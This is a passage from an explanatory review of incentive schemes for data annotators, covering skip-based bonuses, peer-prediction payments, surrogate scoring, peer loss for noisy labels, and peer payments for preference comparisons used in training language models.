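| Textures | 24 | 4 | 40¢ | 50¢ |
| Blurred film certificate | 11 | 2 | 40¢ | 50¢ |
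| Blurred script of a play | 12 | 2 | 40¢ | 50¢ |
| Audio clips | 10 | 2 | 40¢ | 50¢ |

People who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, and the average payment was similar or lower in most tasks. In the group that reported confidence, answers people marked as more certain were right more often.

Any skip button that people use sensibly should reduce errors among attempted questions, since people skip the ones they find hard. A fairer test is whether the requester gets better answers to all the questions. For the five multiple-choice tasks, Shah and Zhou took random groups of three to eleven annotators and calculated the majority answer to each question. The groups that could skip had a lower error rate in most cases, often less than half that of the groups that could not.

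This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the payment rule caused the improvement, because the comparison group had no skip button as well as a different bonus. People might have skipped just as sensibly for a flat fee. Testing this would have required a group with the button and ordinary pay. The largest possible bonus was also higher under the multiplication rule in every task, and this alone may have attracted people's attention.

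The comparison group's bonus also depended on accuracy, so the experiment compared two ways of rewarding accuracy. It did not measure how much either one improves on flat pay.

Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. People worked under the rule for only a few minutes and for small sums, and the researchers did not expect moderate changes to the amounts to affect the results much. If they are right, the results are little evidence for or against the exact payments the theory recommends. The theory matters more when people work under a rule for months and have time to look for ways around it.

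Neither experiment gives much support to the fourth premise, that annotators respond to scores by working harder. Liu and colleagues gave everyone the same bonus, and Shah and Zhou changed the payment and the task at the same time. A convincing test would randomly assign people to flat pay or to a bonus for checked accuracy, with the same screen, golden questions and average earnings in both groups.

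#### From better labels to better models

Neither team trained a model on the labels it bought, so the benefit to a model has to be estimated. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a skip button with the multiplication rule halves the error rate from 20% to 10%. Each remaining label is then worth (0.8/0.6)² = 1.78 times as much, by the sample-size formula for random noise. If annotators skip a quarter of the questions, the whole set is still worth a third more than the original. The gain disappears once they skip about 44%.

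This estimate assumes that the skipped questions are a random selection, but people skip the questions they find hard. A classifier trained on the remaining answers gets few examples of blurred trucks or unusual dogs, and may do badly on them. In preference data, the skipped pairs would mostly be close calls, so skipping would have much the same benefits and drawbacks as filtering out doubtful pairs. Shah and Zhou suggest sending the skipped items to experts, so that the most expensive labour goes to the items that need it.

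## Paying annotators by comparing them with each other

Golden questions and expert audits require someone who can supply the right answer. Peer prediction instead scores an annotator's reports by their statistical relation to other annotators' reports, so the requester only has to buy more labels. If peer prediction works, it establishes the third premise in the case for incentives, that requesters can score quality without knowing the truth.

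### Output agreement

The simplest peer score is output agreement, which pays an annotator for giving the same answer as another annotator. Two people who look carefully at a photograph of a dog will usually both say "dog", so honest answers often get paid. But when one answer is much more common than the other, an annotator can expect to earn more by giving the common answer even when they believe the other is correct.

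Suppose two honest annotators label social media posts as harmful or fine, with these results:

| | Colleague says "harmful" | Colleague says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator says "harmful" | 6% | 9% |
| Annotator says "fine" | 9% | 76% |

The annotator and the colleague each call 15% of posts harmful. When a post looks harmful to the annotator, the colleague agrees in 6 cases out of 15, so an honest answer earns the payment 40% of the time and answering "fine" earns it 60% of the time. Someone who answers "fine" to every post without reading agrees with an honest colleague on 85% of posts, while an honest annotator agrees on 82%. If both answer "fine" to every post, they always agree.

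This can happen even when annotators are good at their job. The same table would result if 6.25% of posts were truly harmful and each annotator was independently right 90% of the time. Most reports of harm would then be false alarms, because harmless posts are so much more common. The requester still needs these reports, because a post that both annotators call harmful has an 84% chance of being harmful. With annotators this accurate, output agreement rewards them for honestly reporting harm only if more than 10% of posts are harmful.

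### Subtracting accidental agreement

Two people who each say "fine" 85% of the time will often give the same answer even about different posts. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a bonus-penalty payment that subtracts this accidental agreement. In the simplest version, an annotator gets one point for agreeing with a colleague about a post, and loses one point if their answer about a second post matches the colleague's answer about a third.

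Honest annotators agree about the same post 82% of the time. On two different posts, both say "harmful" with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 and both say "fine" with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, so they match 74.5% of the time. Their average score is 0.82 − 0.745 = 0.075. Someone who always says "fine" matches an honest colleague 85% of the time whether the posts are the same or different, so their average score is zero. If everyone always says "fine", the score is 1 − 1 = 0. Tossing a coin also averages a score of zero, even if the coin is weighted to say "fine" 85% of the time.

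Honesty also pays on each individual post. Every answer counts once towards a bonus and once towards the penalty for some other post, which gives these expected scores when the colleague is honest:

| Annotator sees | Annotator says | Chance of bonus | Chance of penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | 40% | 15% | +0.25 |
| harmful | fine | 60% | 85% | −0.25 |
| fine | fine | 89.4% | 85% | +0.044 |
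| fine | harmful | 10.6% | 15% | −0.044 |

This balance fails if some answers count towards the penalty more often than others. If an annotator knew that an answer would never count towards a penalty, they would in effect be paid by output agreement again and would say "fine". If an answer counted towards two penalties, they would do better to say "harmful" even about a post that looked fine. Dasgupta and Ghosh therefore use every answer equally often in the penalties, and require that annotators have no reason to expect weaker colleagues on some posts than on others.

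#### What the score measures

If an annotator is right with probability p, a colleague is right with probability q, and a share h of posts is truly harmful, the average score works out as

2·h·(1 − h)·(2p − 1)·(2q − 1)

If annotators toss a coin whenever they are careless, 2p − 1 is proportional to their effort. When an annotator cuts their effort from 100% to 60%, their average score falls from 0.075 to 0.045, or to 0.027 if their colleague does the same. This is close to what a requester wants, because the score rises steadily with effort and nobody has to know the correct answers.

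The score also depends on things the annotator can't control, such as the share of posts that are harmful. If only 1% are, the average score of two honest annotators falls to 0.013, so the requester has to pay more per point to motivate the same work.

Even if careful reading earns an annotator an average of 0.075 points per post, a point has to be worth at least 40 cents to cover three cents' worth of effort. But the score on a single post can be −1, and few people would accept a job in which they might owe money. Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that adding one point to every score prevents this. A careful annotator then averages 1.075 points per post and one who never reads averages 1, so the requester pays everyone at least 40 cents a post on average to motivate three cents' worth of work. Guaranteeing a minimum over a whole batch would cost less, but it would make pay non-linear, which can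 change the incentives.

### What a truthful payment guarantees

Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, distinguish several guarantees that a payment rule can offer:

- A *truthful* rule makes honest reporting an annotator's best choice when the others are honest. A flat fee passes this test, because lying gains nothing, so researchers often also require honesty to pay strictly more than any alternative.
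- Under an *informed truthful* rule, no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest, and any combination in which someone answers without looking pays strictly less.
- Under a *strongly truthful* rule, everyone being honest pays strictly more than any other combination, unless everyone relabels their answers in the same way.

Output agreement isn't even truthful for the posts. An annotator's signal is what they privately believe after looking at an item. Bonus-penalty payments are strongly truthful when there are two labels, any two annotators' signals are positively correlated, and annotators can't tell the items apart before looking at them.

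Even a strongly truthful rule has other equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. If everyone guesses, an annotator who starts reading carefully still earns zero, because the colleague's answers contain no information. Dasgupta and Ghosh show that this equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that the colleague is someone who always reports honestly, even if the requester doesn't know who that is. In practice, the chance can't be too small. If it is 1% and everyone else guesses, reading carefully earns only 0.00075 points, so a point would have to be worth $40 to cover three cents of effort.

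#### Why relabelling survives

Suppose everyone reads the posts carefully but says "fine" when they see harm and "harmful" when they don't. They still agree 82% of the time on the same post and 74.5% of the time on different posts, so they earn the same 0.075.

A rule that uses only the reports can't prevent this. Honest annotators on a platform where most posts were harmful would produce the same reports, and the requester would have to pay them the same. The requester can tell the two cases apart with one outside fact, such as that fewer than half of the posts are harmful. Relabelling isn't very worrying in practice, since it requires everyone to coordinate and earns them nothing extra. Dasgupta and Ghosh call it risky, because annotators who invert their answers lose out if some colleagues are honest.

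### More than two labels

Shnayder and colleagues generalised bonus-penalty payments to any number of labels with a rule called correlated agreement. It starts from a matrix that compares how often two annotators give a pair of labels to the same item with how often they would give that pair to two different items:

Δ(i, j) = P(i and j on the same item) − P(i)·P(j)

For the posts, Δ is 0.06 − 0.0225 = 0.0375 when both annotators say "harmful", 0.0375 when both say "fine", and 0.09 − 0.1275 = −0.0375 for each kind of disagreement. The honest score of 0.075 is the sum of the two entries for agreement. Each row and column adds up to zero, so an annotator who ignores the items earns nothing.

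With more labels, Δ can be positive for two different labels. Suppose annotators sort photographs of animals, call a quarter of them apes, a quarter monkeys and half leopards, and often confuse apes with monkeys. The matrix might be:

| | Ape | Monkey | Leopard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ape | 0.0775 | 0.0375 | −0.115 |
| Monkey | 0.0375 | 0.0775 | −0.115 |
| Leopard | −0.115 | −0.115 | 0.23 |

Under a bonus-penalty payment, honest annotators earn the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.385. If they agree to call every ape a monkey, they also earn the two entries of 0.0375, for a total of 0.46. The payment therefore rewards them for ignoring a distinction that the requester wanted.

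Correlated agreement removes this temptation by counting two labels as a match whenever their entry in Δ is positive. "Ape" and "monkey" now match, so honest annotators earn 0.46 too. No strategy can earn more, because any strategy's score is a sum of some entries in Δ, and the score for honest reporting includes all the positive entries and no negative ones. Answering without looking still earns zero. Correlated agreement is therefore informed truthful for any number of labels.

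But annotators who call every ape a monkey still earn 0.46. They lose nothing by looking just long enough to see that an animal isn't a leopard, so they have no reason to tell apes from monkeys if doing so takes effort. This is a serious weakness, because people tend to confuse similar categories, and such errors harmed the classifier more than random ones in Khan and Misri's experiment.

Shnayder and colleagues prove that for a matrix of this form, no scoring table makes the payment strongly truthful. To stop one annotator from swapping the two names, exact matches must earn more than ape–monkey pairs. But then both annotators can gain by agreeing on one name for both animals, because this turns every ape–monkey pair into an exact match.

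Ratings on a scale are easier. If two people grade essays from one to five, a one from one grader tends to go with a one or a two from the other, and a two with a one, a two or a three. Each grade has its own pattern of matches. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the general condition. If no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern of positive and negative entries, an annotator with honest colleagues earns strictly more by being honest than by responding in any other way.

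Shnayder and colleagues checked how often such conditions hold by computing Δ for each of 104 questions, using 325,523 grades that students on 17 online courses gave to one another's work. Plain bonus-penalty payments would have been strongly truthful for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none of those with more. In about half of all the questions, no two grades had the same pattern. The students weren't working under any of these payment rules, so the data show which rules would fit the task but not whether those rules would have made anyone grade more carefully.

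To use correlated agreement, the requester has to know which entries of Δ are positive or estimate this from the reports. The requester can do so by splitting the items into two halves and using each half to decide which pairs of labels count as matches in the other. Annotators have little to gain by manipulating the estimates, because no set of matches pays more than the correct set does under honest reporting. But the number of items that guarantees good estimates grows with the cube of the number of labels, so ten labels require 125 times as many items as two labels.

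### What the requester has to know or ask

The method that gave peer prediction its name required the requester to know much more. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser assumed that the requester knew the probability of every pair of answers, such as the 6% chance that both annotators say "harmful". The requester uses these probabilities to turn each annotator's answer into a prediction about the colleague's. The predicted chance that the colleague will say "harmful" is 40% if the annotator says "harmful" and 10.6% if the annotator says "fine".

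The payment is then a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives people their highest expected score when they state the probability they believe. One example is the Brier score, 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An annotator who sees a harmful post has an expected score of 0.76 for saying so and 0.67 for saying "fine". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but another pays more. Honest annotators average 0.88, and they would get 0.99 if everyone always said "fine".

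*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid needing these probabilities. The requester can ask annotators about them, or give each annotator several similar items, as Dasgupta and Ghosh do.

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how often others will give each answer. It rewards accurate predictions, as well as answers that are more common than people predicted. On a truly harmful post, 90% of annotators would say "harmful", but their predictions for that answer would average less than 40%, so "harmful" would earn a reward. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), this was the first peer-prediction method that the requester could run without knowing such details.

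The serum is poorly suited to buying labels, however. Its guarantee requires many people to answer each question, which would be too expensive for a million posts. Annotators must also predict how others will answer, and Shnayder and colleagues note that people are notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities.

A simpler fix is to keep output agreement but pay more for agreeing on a rare answer. If the payment is one divided by how common the answer is, agreeing on "harmful" pays 6.7 and agreeing on "fine" pays 1.2. Someone who sees a harmful post then expects to earn 2.7 by answering honestly and 0.7 by lying. But if the requester sets these rates in advance, everyone can say "harmful" every time and collect 6.7 a post.

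| Method | What the requester must know | What each annotator provides |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | That each answer, once seen, is also the colleague's likeliest answer | One answer |
| Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser | The probability of every pair of answers | One answer |
| Bayesian truth serum | Nothing about the probabilities | One answer and a prediction, from many people |
| Bonus-penalty, two labels | That honest answers are positively correlated | Answers to several similar items |
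| Correlated agreement | Which pairs of labels go together, or enough reports to estimate this | Answers to several similar items |

### Where the assumptions fail

#### Similar items

The penalty compares answers to different posts as if they came from the same pool. Suppose half the posts come from a gardening forum with no harmful posts, and half from a politics forum where 12.5% are harmful. The overall share is still 6.25%, so honest annotators still average 0.075. One annotator stops reading the posts and calls every politics post harmful and every gardening post fine. They agree with an honest colleague on 90% of the gardening posts and 20% of the politics posts, or 55% overall, and on 50% of pairs of different posts. So they score 0.05, two thirds of the honest average.

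The requester can fix this by drawing the penalty posts from the same forum as the bonus post, which reduces this annotator's score to zero. But that works only for differences the requester knows about. Annotators may notice others, such as post length, and the problem is worse if they coordinate on one.

#### Several items each

Bonus-penalty payments and correlated agreement work with as few as two annotators and three items, as long as both annotators label at least one of the same items. These conditions are easy to meet for posts and photographs, but harder for expert projects that take several hours per task, because a second answer doubles an already large bill and the tasks may all be different.

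#### Independent errors

Dasgupta and Ghosh's model assumes that annotators make mistakes independently for any given true answer, but the clustered mistakes in CIFAR-10N showed that real annotators don't. Honesty can still pay when annotators share mistakes, because people who misread a post in the same way still agree about it, but the score then measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Peer prediction can penalise the best annotators for correcting a mistake that their colleagues share. Suppose an expert recognises a sarcastic post as harmless and knows that 90% of colleagues will take it literally and call it harmful. If colleagues call 15% of all posts harmful, the expert's expected score is 0.10 − 0.85 = −0.75 for the correct answer and 0.90 − 0.15 = +0.75 for the common mistake.

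#### Similar annotators

Correlated agreement doesn't need annotators to be equally accurate. It requires only that the same pairs of labels be positively correlated for every pair of people, which for two labels means that everyone's answers are positively correlated. But an annotator's pay depends on the colleague's accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.075 with an equally good colleague and 0.019 with one who is right 60% of the time. Choosing a colleague at random for each post evens out these differences over a large batch.

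The payment fails if two groups tend to give opposite answers. If one group usually labels a post "harmful" when the other labels it "fine", annotators from different groups agree on the same post less often than they would by chance, and an annotator paired with someone from the other group earns more by lying. This is unlikely for questions of fact but a real risk for preference comparisons, where honest people disagree.

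### Using a classifier as the colleague

Comparing annotators with each other means buying two labels for many items, though the money would often be better spent labelling new ones. Liu and Chen avoid most of this duplication by comparing each annotator with a classifier. The requester trains the classifier on everyone else's labels, using a loss correction like Natarajan and colleagues' so that the noise cancels out on average. The classifier then predicts a label for the annotator's item, and the annotator's pay depends on how their label compares with the prediction. The requester gives only a small random sample of items to two people, to estimate the noise rates. If that sample is 10%, a requester with 1,000 posts buys 1,100 labels instead of 2,000.

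This method suits mixed items better because the classifier uses each item's features and can learn that gardening posts are rarely harmful. Liu and Chen prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if a classifier can predict the true labels better than chance, annotators' answers contain some information, and the requester knows what share of items is truly positive. The method can also be set up so that annotators all giving the same answer every time, or all swapping the two labels, is not an equilibrium. The main analysis assumes that all annotators are equally accurate and follow the same strategy.

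The classifier is only as reliable a basis for comparison as the labels it learns from. If most annotators mistake sarcasm for abuse, the classifier will learn to do the same, and an expert who labels sarcasm correctly will still lose money.

### Scoring against a noisy answer

A requester can also correct the score itself for the colleague's mistakes. Liu, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules*, ask annotators for a probability, such as a 90% chance that a post is harmful, and want to pay the score that a proper scoring rule would give if the truth were known. They have only a colleague's answer, which misses a share m of harmful posts and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. Write S(1) for the proper score if the post is harmful and S(0) for the score if it is harmless. The payment is

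[ (1 − f)·S(1) − m·S(0) ] / (1 − m − f) if the colleague says "harmful"

[ (1 − m)·S(0) − f·S(1) ] / (1 − m − f) if the colleague says "fine"

This is the loss correction from Natarajan et al., applied to scores instead of losses. Suppose the colleague is wrong 20% of the time about both kinds of post, and the annotator reports a 90% chance of harm. The Brier score would be 0.99 for a harmful post and 0.19 for a harmless one. The corrected payment is 1.26 if the colleague labels the post harmful and −0.08 if the colleague labels it harmless. If the post is truly harmful, the colleague labels it correctly 80% of the time, so the average payment is 0.8 × 1.26 − 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.99, the same as if the requester had known the truth.

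#### Finding the error rates

The requester doesn't know m, f or the share of harmful posts, but can estimate them from how often annotators agree. Because there are three unknowns, the requester needs three measurements: how often one annotator says "harmful", how often two both say it about the same post, and how often three do.

In the example with 6.25% harmful posts and annotators who are right 90% of the time, these frequencies are 15%, 6% and 4.65%. Only two explanations fit all three frequencies. Either 6.25% of posts are harmful and annotators flag 90% of those and 10% of the rest, or 93.75% are harmful and annotators flag 10% of those and 90% of the rest. These are the honest and relabelled cases, and the requester can choose between them knowing only whether harmful posts are in the minority. Measuring agreement among four or more people gives no further information.

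With enough items and annotators, honesty is then the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as their reports contain some information on average. This is a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, because annotators don't have to trust their colleagues to be honest. Even if all the others inverted their answers, the formula would use the estimated error rates to correct for it. The guarantee requires that annotators make their errors independently and use the same strategy on every item.

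#### A test on fourteen datasets

Liu, Wang and Chen tested the scores on 14 datasets of human predictions and answers where the truth was known. Seven came from geopolitical and economic forecasting projects, and seven from an MIT study with questions about state capitals, the prices of artworks and general trivia. The researchers scored each person with and without the true answers and measured how closely the two scores matched.

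Surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the actual Brier scores in nine of the 14 datasets. The next-best method, which scores people against an adjusted average of everyone's predictions, reached that level in at most six, and correlated agreement in none. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favoured surrogate scoring because the other methods had different goals. Correlated agreement, for instance, was designed to give people an incentive to be honest, not to reproduce a Brier score.

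This is good evidence for the third premise, since it shows that a requester can often tell accurate people from inaccurate ones without an answer key. But the datasets averaged between 18 and 1,301 answers per question, and most requesters buy only a few labels per item. The researchers also calculated the scores afterwards, so nobody had a reason to game them. The test shows that the scores can measure accuracy, but not that paying people based on them would make answers more accurate.

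### The peer loss

The borrowing also works in the other direction. Liu and Guo (2019), in *Peer Loss Functions*, apply a bonus-penalty payment to a classifier during training. They treat the classifier as an annotator and the noisy labels as the colleague's answers. For each training item n, they pick two other items at random, a and b, and use the loss

peer loss = ℓ(prediction for n, label of n) − ℓ(prediction for a, label of b)

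where ℓ is an ordinary loss. The first term penalises the classifier for disagreeing with the label of an item. The second gives back the loss it would expect from matching its predictions with unrelated labels, so a classifier that always predicts the same category gains nothing from that category being common.

The peer loss doesn't need the noise rates because noise changes it in a very simple way. When labels are wrong, the average ordinary loss shrinks by a factor of 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋, where ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the noise rates for positive and negative items, and gains an extra term that depends on how often the classifier makes each prediction, but not on whether those predictions are right. The same extra term appears in both halves of the peer loss and cancels. What remains is

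average peer loss on noisy labels = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × average peer loss on clean labels

Noise therefore multiplies every classifier's average peer loss by the same positive number, so the classifier with the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones. Suppose half of a set of comments are abusive, and annotators miss 30% of those but never flag a harmless one. A perfect classifier disagrees with 15% of the labels and with 50% of randomly matched ones, so its peer loss is 0.15 − 0.50 = −0.35. On clean labels it would be −0.5, so the noise multiplies it by 0.7. A classifier that calls everything harmless has a peer loss of zero on both clean and noisy labels.

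The peer loss gives the two categories' error rates equal weight even when one category is much rarer, so it can favour a classifier that makes more mistakes overall. For example, 6.25% of the posts are harmful, and one classifier misses 10% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, while another misses 30% and wrongly flags 1%. The first has the lower peer loss because its error rates add up to 15% rather than 31%, although it is wrong about 5.3% of all posts and the second about 2.8%. Liu and Guo suggest putting a weight on the second term of the loss and tuning it on held-out noisy data. The ideal weight depends on the noise rates, so the method is fully independent of them only when the categories are balanced.

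In an experiment on a small diabetes dataset with 40% of labels flipped, the peer loss reached 71.9% accuracy when the researchers balanced the categories. Natarajan and colleagues' correction reached 64.5%, even though it was given the true noise rates. Without balancing, the peer loss reached 65.1% and the correction 68.5%. On CIFAR-10, with errors spread evenly over the other nine categories, the peer loss beat ordinary training by 1.1 percentage points at 20% noise and 1.7 at 40%.

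The peer loss's guarantee also assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the item's true category. Real annotators break this assumption because they make more mistakes on ambiguous items, but the peer loss still beat ordinary training in Wei and colleagues' tests on human errors.

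## Peer payment for preference comparisons

Bonus-penalty payments rely on the assumption that items are interchangeable, so an annotator's answer about one post gives no information about a colleague's answer to another. Preference comparisons often violate this assumption. When annotators compare several responses to the same prompt, each response appears in more than one pair, and someone who prefers A to B has reason to think a colleague is more likely to prefer A to C.

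This distorts the penalty, so annotators' pay would depend on which pairs they happened to get. Suppose all quality rankings of three responses, A, B and C, are equally likely, and annotators pick the better of any two 80% of the time. Two people who compare A with B then agree 68% of the time. If the penalty comes from an unrelated prompt, the answers match by chance 50% of the time, so the average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. If it comes from a colleague's comparison of A with C, the answers match 56% of the time and the score falls to 0.12. Listing that pair as C and A instead raises the score to 0.24.

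A requester could base every penalty on another prompt, but would still have to buy two labels for the pair that earns the bonus. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment that uses the connections between pairs and doesn't need two people to judge the same pair.

### Three annotators and three responses

Alice compares response A with response B, Bob compares C with B, and Carol compares C with A. Two annotators match if both choose the first response in their pair, or both choose the second. Alice gets two points for matching Bob and loses two for matching Carol.

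Suppose Alice prefers A, Bob chooses C over B, and Carol chooses A over C. Alice and Bob both chose the first response in their pair, so she gets two points. Carol chose the second, so Alice loses nothing and ends with +2. If she had said B instead, she would have matched Carol but not Bob, and ended with −2. These are all the possibilities:

| Bob chooses | Carol chooses | Order implied | Alice says A | Alice says B |
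|---|---|---|---|---|
| C over B | A over C | A, C, B | +2 | −2 |
| B over C | C over A | B, C, A | −2 | +2 |
| C over B | C over A | C is best | 0 | 0 |
| B over C | A over C | C is worst | 0 | 0 |

Alice's answer affects her pay only when Bob's and Carol's answers rank C between A and B. She then earns two points if her answer fits their order, and loses two if it creates a circle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A. The requester can use the same three answers to set Bob's and Carol's pay, so no two people have to make the same comparison.

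If Alice, Bob and Carol each pick the better response 80% of the time, then when Alice prefers A, Bob chooses C 56% of the time and Carol 44%. Alice averages 2 × (0.56 − 0.44) = 0.24 points if she answers honestly, −0.24 if she lies and zero if she guesses. The requester can add two points to every payment so that nobody owes money. Chen and colleagues suggest adding one, but that would leave the lowest payment at −1.

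### Why honesty is the best reply

The argument assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if people choose A over B more than half the time and B over C more than half the time, they choose A over C more often than they make either of those choices. The Bradley–Terry formula has this property. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 78% of the time.

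Now suppose that A really is better than B. There are three places where C could fall:

- If C is the best, it usually beats both, but it beats B more often than it beats A.
- If C is in the middle, it usually beats B and usually loses to A.
- If C is the worst, it usually loses to both, but it loses to B less often.

In every case C does better against B than against A, so Bob is more likely than Carol to choose C. Alice doesn't need to know where C falls. Her preference for A is evidence that A is better than B, so she can expect to match Bob more often than she matches Carol if she reports it. The same reasoning works in reverse if she prefers B.

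Chen and colleagues call this relationship uniform dominance. Bob's answer uniformly dominates Carol's if it is more likely than Carol's to match Alice's private judgement, whichever response Alice prefers. When this condition holds and her peers answer honestly, Alice does best by answering honestly too. The proof also assumes that all the responses look equally promising before anyone reads them, and that annotators differ only by chance in how they judge quality.

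A weaker kind of transitivity isn't enough. Suppose the responses have a true order, and people choose the better of two neighbouring responses 90% of the time but the better of the top and bottom ones only 60% of the time. This could happen if similar responses are easy to compare and very different ones are hard. In this example from the paper's appendix, Alice would lose 0.21 points on average if she answered honestly.

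The paper also proves that this payment is essentially the only one that works. Any payment based on three such answers that makes honesty strictly best in every case of uniform dominance must be a positive multiple of this one, plus an amount that depends only on Bob's and Carol's answers. For example, a payment that favoured one of Alice's answers when Bob and Carol agreed with each other would fail, because in a situation where they almost always agreed, Alice would favour that answer whatever she had seen.

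If all annotators follow the same strategy, no equilibrium pays more than honesty, and the only one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reverses their answers. If everyone guesses, they earn nothing. Annotators who follow different strategies might find an equilibrium that pays more, but Chen and colleagues consider this unlikely because it would take complex coordination.

### Sushi and Lady Gaga

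The main test used rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 Japanese women aged 30 to 49. They had mostly grown up in the same part of the country and had spent more than five minutes on the task. The researchers chose women similar to one another so that the data would fit their assumptions better. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other people at random, read the three comparisons off the rankings, and calculated her payment. They did this 100 times and averaged the results.

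Over 75% of the women would have received a positive payment for their real rankings. When the researchers replaced everyone's comparisons with random answers, only about half would have. If one woman had answered at random while the others kept their real rankings, she would have done worse than by giving her real ranking.

The average payment was 0.137 points, compared with about 0.67 if all the women had ranked the sushi identically. With an expected payment as small as 0.137, a woman would still end up at or below zero after 100 comparisons roughly one time in six, so chance could explain much of the shortfall among the remaining quarter. In the group's overall preferences, strong transitivity held for only 69% of the sets of three, so the payment seems to work despite some violations of the theory's assumptions.

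A second test used a friendship network of 1,892 users on the music site Last.fm. The question was whether a user listened to a particular artist, rather than a comparison between items. A variant of the payment rewarded users for matching a friend's answer and charged them for matching a non-friend's. For Lady Gaga, 76% of users would have received a positive payment for honest answers, with an average of 0.37 points, compared with about zero for random answers. For the Beatles, the honest average was only 0.137, which suggests that friendship is a weaker predictor of who listens to them.

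Nobody was paid under either mechanism. The researchers took existing data, treated it as honest, and calculated what people would have earned. The results therefore suggest that the score can distinguish real preferences from random clicking, but they can't show that the payment would make anyone read more carefully. The researchers also compared honest answers only with random ones, although reporting whatever seems popular is a more tempting strategy.

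### When tastes are divided

Suppose 70% of annotators like short answers and 30% like detailed ones, the two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, and nobody makes mistakes. An honest annotator in the majority then averages 0.27 points per comparison, while an honest one in the minority averages −0.27 and could average 0.27 by reporting the opposite of what they think.

If every minority annotator gave the majority's answer, the labels would be unanimous. The dataset would wrongly suggest that no annotator prefers detail, even though the requester had paid for honest preferences. Annotators who don't realise that their taste is unusual may stay honest for a while, but low pay gives them a reason to change their answers or leave.

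The problem is milder when tastes differ but are not opposed. If the minority's order is unrelated to the majority's, honest minority annotators average 0.2 points, because the 30% of peers who share their taste still tend to agree with them. But an annotator who can guess what the majority likes would average 0.47 points by imitating it.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with an example about phones. Early adopters want the newest technology and late adopters want stability and low prices, so an early adopter whose pay depends on two late adopters' answers may have a reason to lie. They argue that their assumption is reasonable where people broadly agree on a ranking, as with the quality of language models' outputs, and less so for politics. When they repeated the sushi test on all 5,000 people in the dataset, rather than on a group of similar people, 78.5% would have received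 a positive payment.

This reply is only partly convincing. Reversing all of a person's answers reverses the sign of their payment, so the other 21.5% would have earned at least as much by reporting the opposite of their tastes. Some of them were unlucky, but the result doesn't show that honesty was best for people with unusual tastes. When comparing language model responses, people may well agree that a correct answer is better than a wrong one, but many pairs are close calls about tone, length or how cautious to be.

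### Paying for whole rankings

When annotators rank several responses at once, a requester can use a simpler payment. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare each annotator's ranking with other annotators' rankings of the same responses. The payment is the number of pairs that two annotators put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders. If Alice ranks four responses A, B, C, D and Bob ranks them B, A, C, D, they agree on five of the six pairs, so each earns 5 − 1 = 4 points.

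This is a form of output agreement, which fails when one answer is much more common than the others. Rankings avoid that problem if every order is equally likely before anyone reads the responses. Alice then has no popular answer to report instead of her own, and once she prefers A to B, she should expect a peer to agree more often than not.

Honest reporting raises Alice's average payment. As long as her peers are honest, it also gives her at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount as any other ranking would. This second property matters to someone who needs a minimum score to keep their job and doesn't care about the average. The proof turns a false ranking into the honest one by swapping neighbouring responses, one pair at a time, and shows that no swap lowers the chance of reaching any given amount.

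The later payment also allows for differences in annotators' accuracy, which the 2024 version does not. But it still assumes that everyone's judgements tend towards the same true order, so it doesn't protect people with opposite tastes. It also requires at least two people to judge each pair.

Annotators could all earn the maximum payment by submitting the same fixed ranking without reading the responses. The researchers suggest preventing this by shuffling and rephrasing the responses separately for each annotator. Shuffling would stop annotators from agreeing to rank responses in the order shown, but they could still agree to rank them by length. Rephrasing is riskier because it can change the qualities the requester wants annotators to judge.

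In tests on simulated rankings and the sushi data, honest reports tended to receive higher payments. The payments also changed more with report quality, relative to their random variation, than payments under the other methods tested. As in 2024, the tests only calculated payments and did not involve paid annotators.

### Adding effort

The 2024 model assumes that annotators already have an opinion and only decide whether to report it. In practice, they also decide how carefully to read. If annotators toss a coin for the pairs they don't read, the 2024 payment rewards effort, since Alice's average falls from 0.24 to 0.144 points when she reads only 60% of her pairs. But Chen and colleagues don't include the cost of effort in their analysis, and say that more than two levels of effort would require further assumptions.

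*Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025), a workshop-style proposal, models annotators who choose both how much effort to make and whether to be truthful. It keeps the assumptions that developers make when they train reward models, and defines three properties that a good payment should have. "Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility" concerns annotators who all report without looking at the items they compare, "ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility" is a version of the requirement that honesty be an equilibrium, and "effort competitiveness" concerns the reward for working harder.

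They also propose a family of payments called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they "hope to prove" can satisfy all three, but they do not appear to have published the proofs as of October 2026. Until they do, the proposal is useful as a description of what a payment for preference data should achieve, but it does not show that any payment can achieve it.

### Annotators who want to steer the model

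All of these payments assume that annotators care about money and have no interest in what the model learns. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour their politics might give up a few cents per comparison to influence its training. A crowdworker who labels a few hundred pairs out of 100,000 has little influence, but a member of a small expert panel has much more.

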